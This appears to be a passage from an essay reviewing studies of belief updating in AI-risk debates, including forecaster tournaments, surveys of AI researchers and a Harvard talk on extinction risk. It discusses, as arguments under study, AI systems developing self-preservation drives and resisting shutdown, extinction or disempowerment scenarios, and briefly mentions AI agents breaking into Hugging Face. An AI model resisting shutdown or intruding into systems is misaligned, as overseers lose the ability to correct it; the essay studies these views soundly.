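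The two groups' longer-term forecasts were closer. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work. The skeptics saw a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, of at least one very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population. However, the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the skeptics expected it to be spread over the centuries. When asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median skeptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045.

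Many of these skeptics were therefore more doubtful about how soon AI would become dangerous than about whether it would. LeCun and Pinker differ from them because their main arguments are meant to hold no matter when advanced AI arrives. Several of the skeptics called their own risk estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The replies to the dominance argument could not have changed their views much, because they already accepted much of what those replies were meant to prove.

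The two groups also started from different views of history. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and were more willing to trust arguments with several steps. Both comparisons have obvious weaknesses. AI has repeatedly arrived ahead of forecasts, so the usual pace of change is a poor guide to it. People also design AI systems and decide how to train them, whereas the extinct mammals had no such control over humans.

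Both groups put more trust in people like themselves. The concerned group found it most informative to ask whether respected alignment researchers would become less worried over the next few years, while the skeptics found it most informative to ask whether superforecasters would become more worried. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said such a change wouldn't affect their estimate. "If they don't convince me now, I am not sure I should be updating," one explained. The concerned group gave superforecasters much more weight than the skeptics gave alignment researchers, but still far less than it gave its own experts.

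This can be reasonable rather than tribal. If a careful friend who shares your doubts about a medicine starts taking it, you may suspect that she has learned something. But if each side waits for its own members to move first, a good argument could take a long time to spread. Rosenberg and colleagues thought that trust in other people's information more likely explained the pattern, though they did not rule out deference or motivated reasoning. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) later presented the work in the journal *Risk Analysis*, so it has at least been peer reviewed, unlike most of the public debate.

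### What AI researchers had heard of

The project's organizers made sure that the skeptics met the arguments. Most people who build AI have had no such preparation.

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of them chosen from submissions to two leading machine-learning conferences. According to *AI Risk Discussions website*, a post introducing the results, the interviews focused on how researchers responded to arguments for risk from advanced systems. Interviews are better than a quiz at showing whether researchers reject an argument or just don't know it, because the interviewer presents the argument first. A researcher's objection may still be only the first thing that came to mind.

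Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used the language model Claude to pick out the main objections from 42 of the transcripts. The resulting statements included that general AI is too far away to worry about, that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Evidently, famous skeptics were not the only people making these arguments. But Field reworded the objections, so the list doesn't show how many researchers raised each one or how they defended it.

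It is also hard to predict whom such a conversation will affect. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) looked for predictors of whether an interview would still have an effect months later, but described the analysis as messy and gave up on publishing the working.

Field then emailed a survey to 1,090 AI researchers and engineers, and 111 replied, mostly academics. The results for four AI safety terms were as follows.

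| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 8% |

The paper's abstract gives 21 percent as the share of experts who had *heard* of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew the term at least fairly well. Even so, most of the experts could not have said much about it.

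They may have known the idea under another name, or understood why the coffee robot would guard its switch without having read Omohundro. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14 percent of them accepted a conclusion close to Russell's while barely knowing the technical term for it.

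### Does ignorance explain the skepticism?

Field found that people who knew AI safety terms were somewhat more concerned about AI risk. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. He suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

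The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Some of the correlation may also come from the safety researchers in the sample, who know the vocabulary because they work on the problem. Around 25 people were familiar with scalable oversight, and about four of them trusted the off switch. If eight of the 25 were safety researchers and none of those eight trusted it, then four of the other 17 did, or 24 percent, which is much closer to 41 percent.

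Cause and effect could also run the other way. Researchers who already worry about AI are probably more likely to read about instrumental convergence than those who think the danger is absurd.

As part of his survey, Field ran an experiment in which he randomly assigned participants one of four passages to read: an excerpt in which Russell sets out his fears about alignment, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of AI in the near future, or a *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated their agreement with the same statements before and after reading.

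Concern rose slightly, but too little for Field to conclude that the readings had an effect. Even Russell's passage, which participants found the most convincing, didn't change their views much. If ignorance were the main cause of their skepticism, a clear explanation from a leading researcher might have done more. But the passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. A modest effect could easily go unnoticed in groups that small.

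This is the closest thing here to a test of a published rebuttal, and it probably understates the effect one can have. Bengio read a whole book by Russell, but it took four years and a new technology before he acted on it. A survey taken a few minutes after he finished the book would have counted him as unmoved.

### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found a larger effect. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. People answered the same survey before and after, choosing one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently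 disempower humanity if companies continued largely unimpeded.

Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched, the median answer rose from the range around 50 percent to the range around 70 percent. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, because 61 percent of the audience didn't change their answer. The effect depended heavily on what people already knew.

| How much they had heard about the topic | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
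|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

An argument may plausibly have most of its effect the first time someone hears it. This would also help explain why two months of discussion had so little effect on people who had debated the subject in 2022. But ten self-described experts are too few to show that experts react differently from other well-informed people. If each had the same 22 percent chance of moving up as those who had heard a great deal, there would be about an 8 percent chance that none of the ten would move up.

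The audience included few obvious skeptics. People had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate beforehand was 50 percent, compared with the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. No comparison group heard a different speaker, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. Some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although their responses were anonymous. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and Kestin ran the conversation, so neither was a detached observer.

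The results are also evidence against treating concern as a sign of knowledge. Before the talk, people who knew more about the arguments were neither more nor less worried than the others. Afterward they were less worried, whereas in Field's survey people who knew more were more worried. The direction of the correlation may depend on who takes part.

### From volunteers to famous skeptics

None of these studies included LeCun, Pinker or anyone in their position. The forecasters received an hourly wage to consider the other side, and Rosenberg and colleagues kept participants' names private. A famous researcher gets neither advantage, and reporters will notice if he changes his mind, so he might be even less likely to do so. But the forecasters hardly changed their views despite having little public reputation to protect, so a critic can't infer pride from LeCun's steadiness alone.

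The studies don't show whether a particular skeptic knew of a rebuttal. We need to know that, among other things, before calling a repeated argument a restatement. Some AI researchers in Field's survey didn't know one of the terms, so ignorance of the rebuttal is a reasonable first guess about an ordinary researcher. It isn't a reasonable guess about LeCun, because he had summarized the subgoal argument himself.

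Asking the same 22 forecasters again would be more informative than another round of debate. In 2023 they wrote down which events would change their estimates and by how much, before AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and before anyone knew how quickly the models would improve. Researchers could compare those predictions with what each person says now and count how often forecasters on each side failed to update as they said they would.
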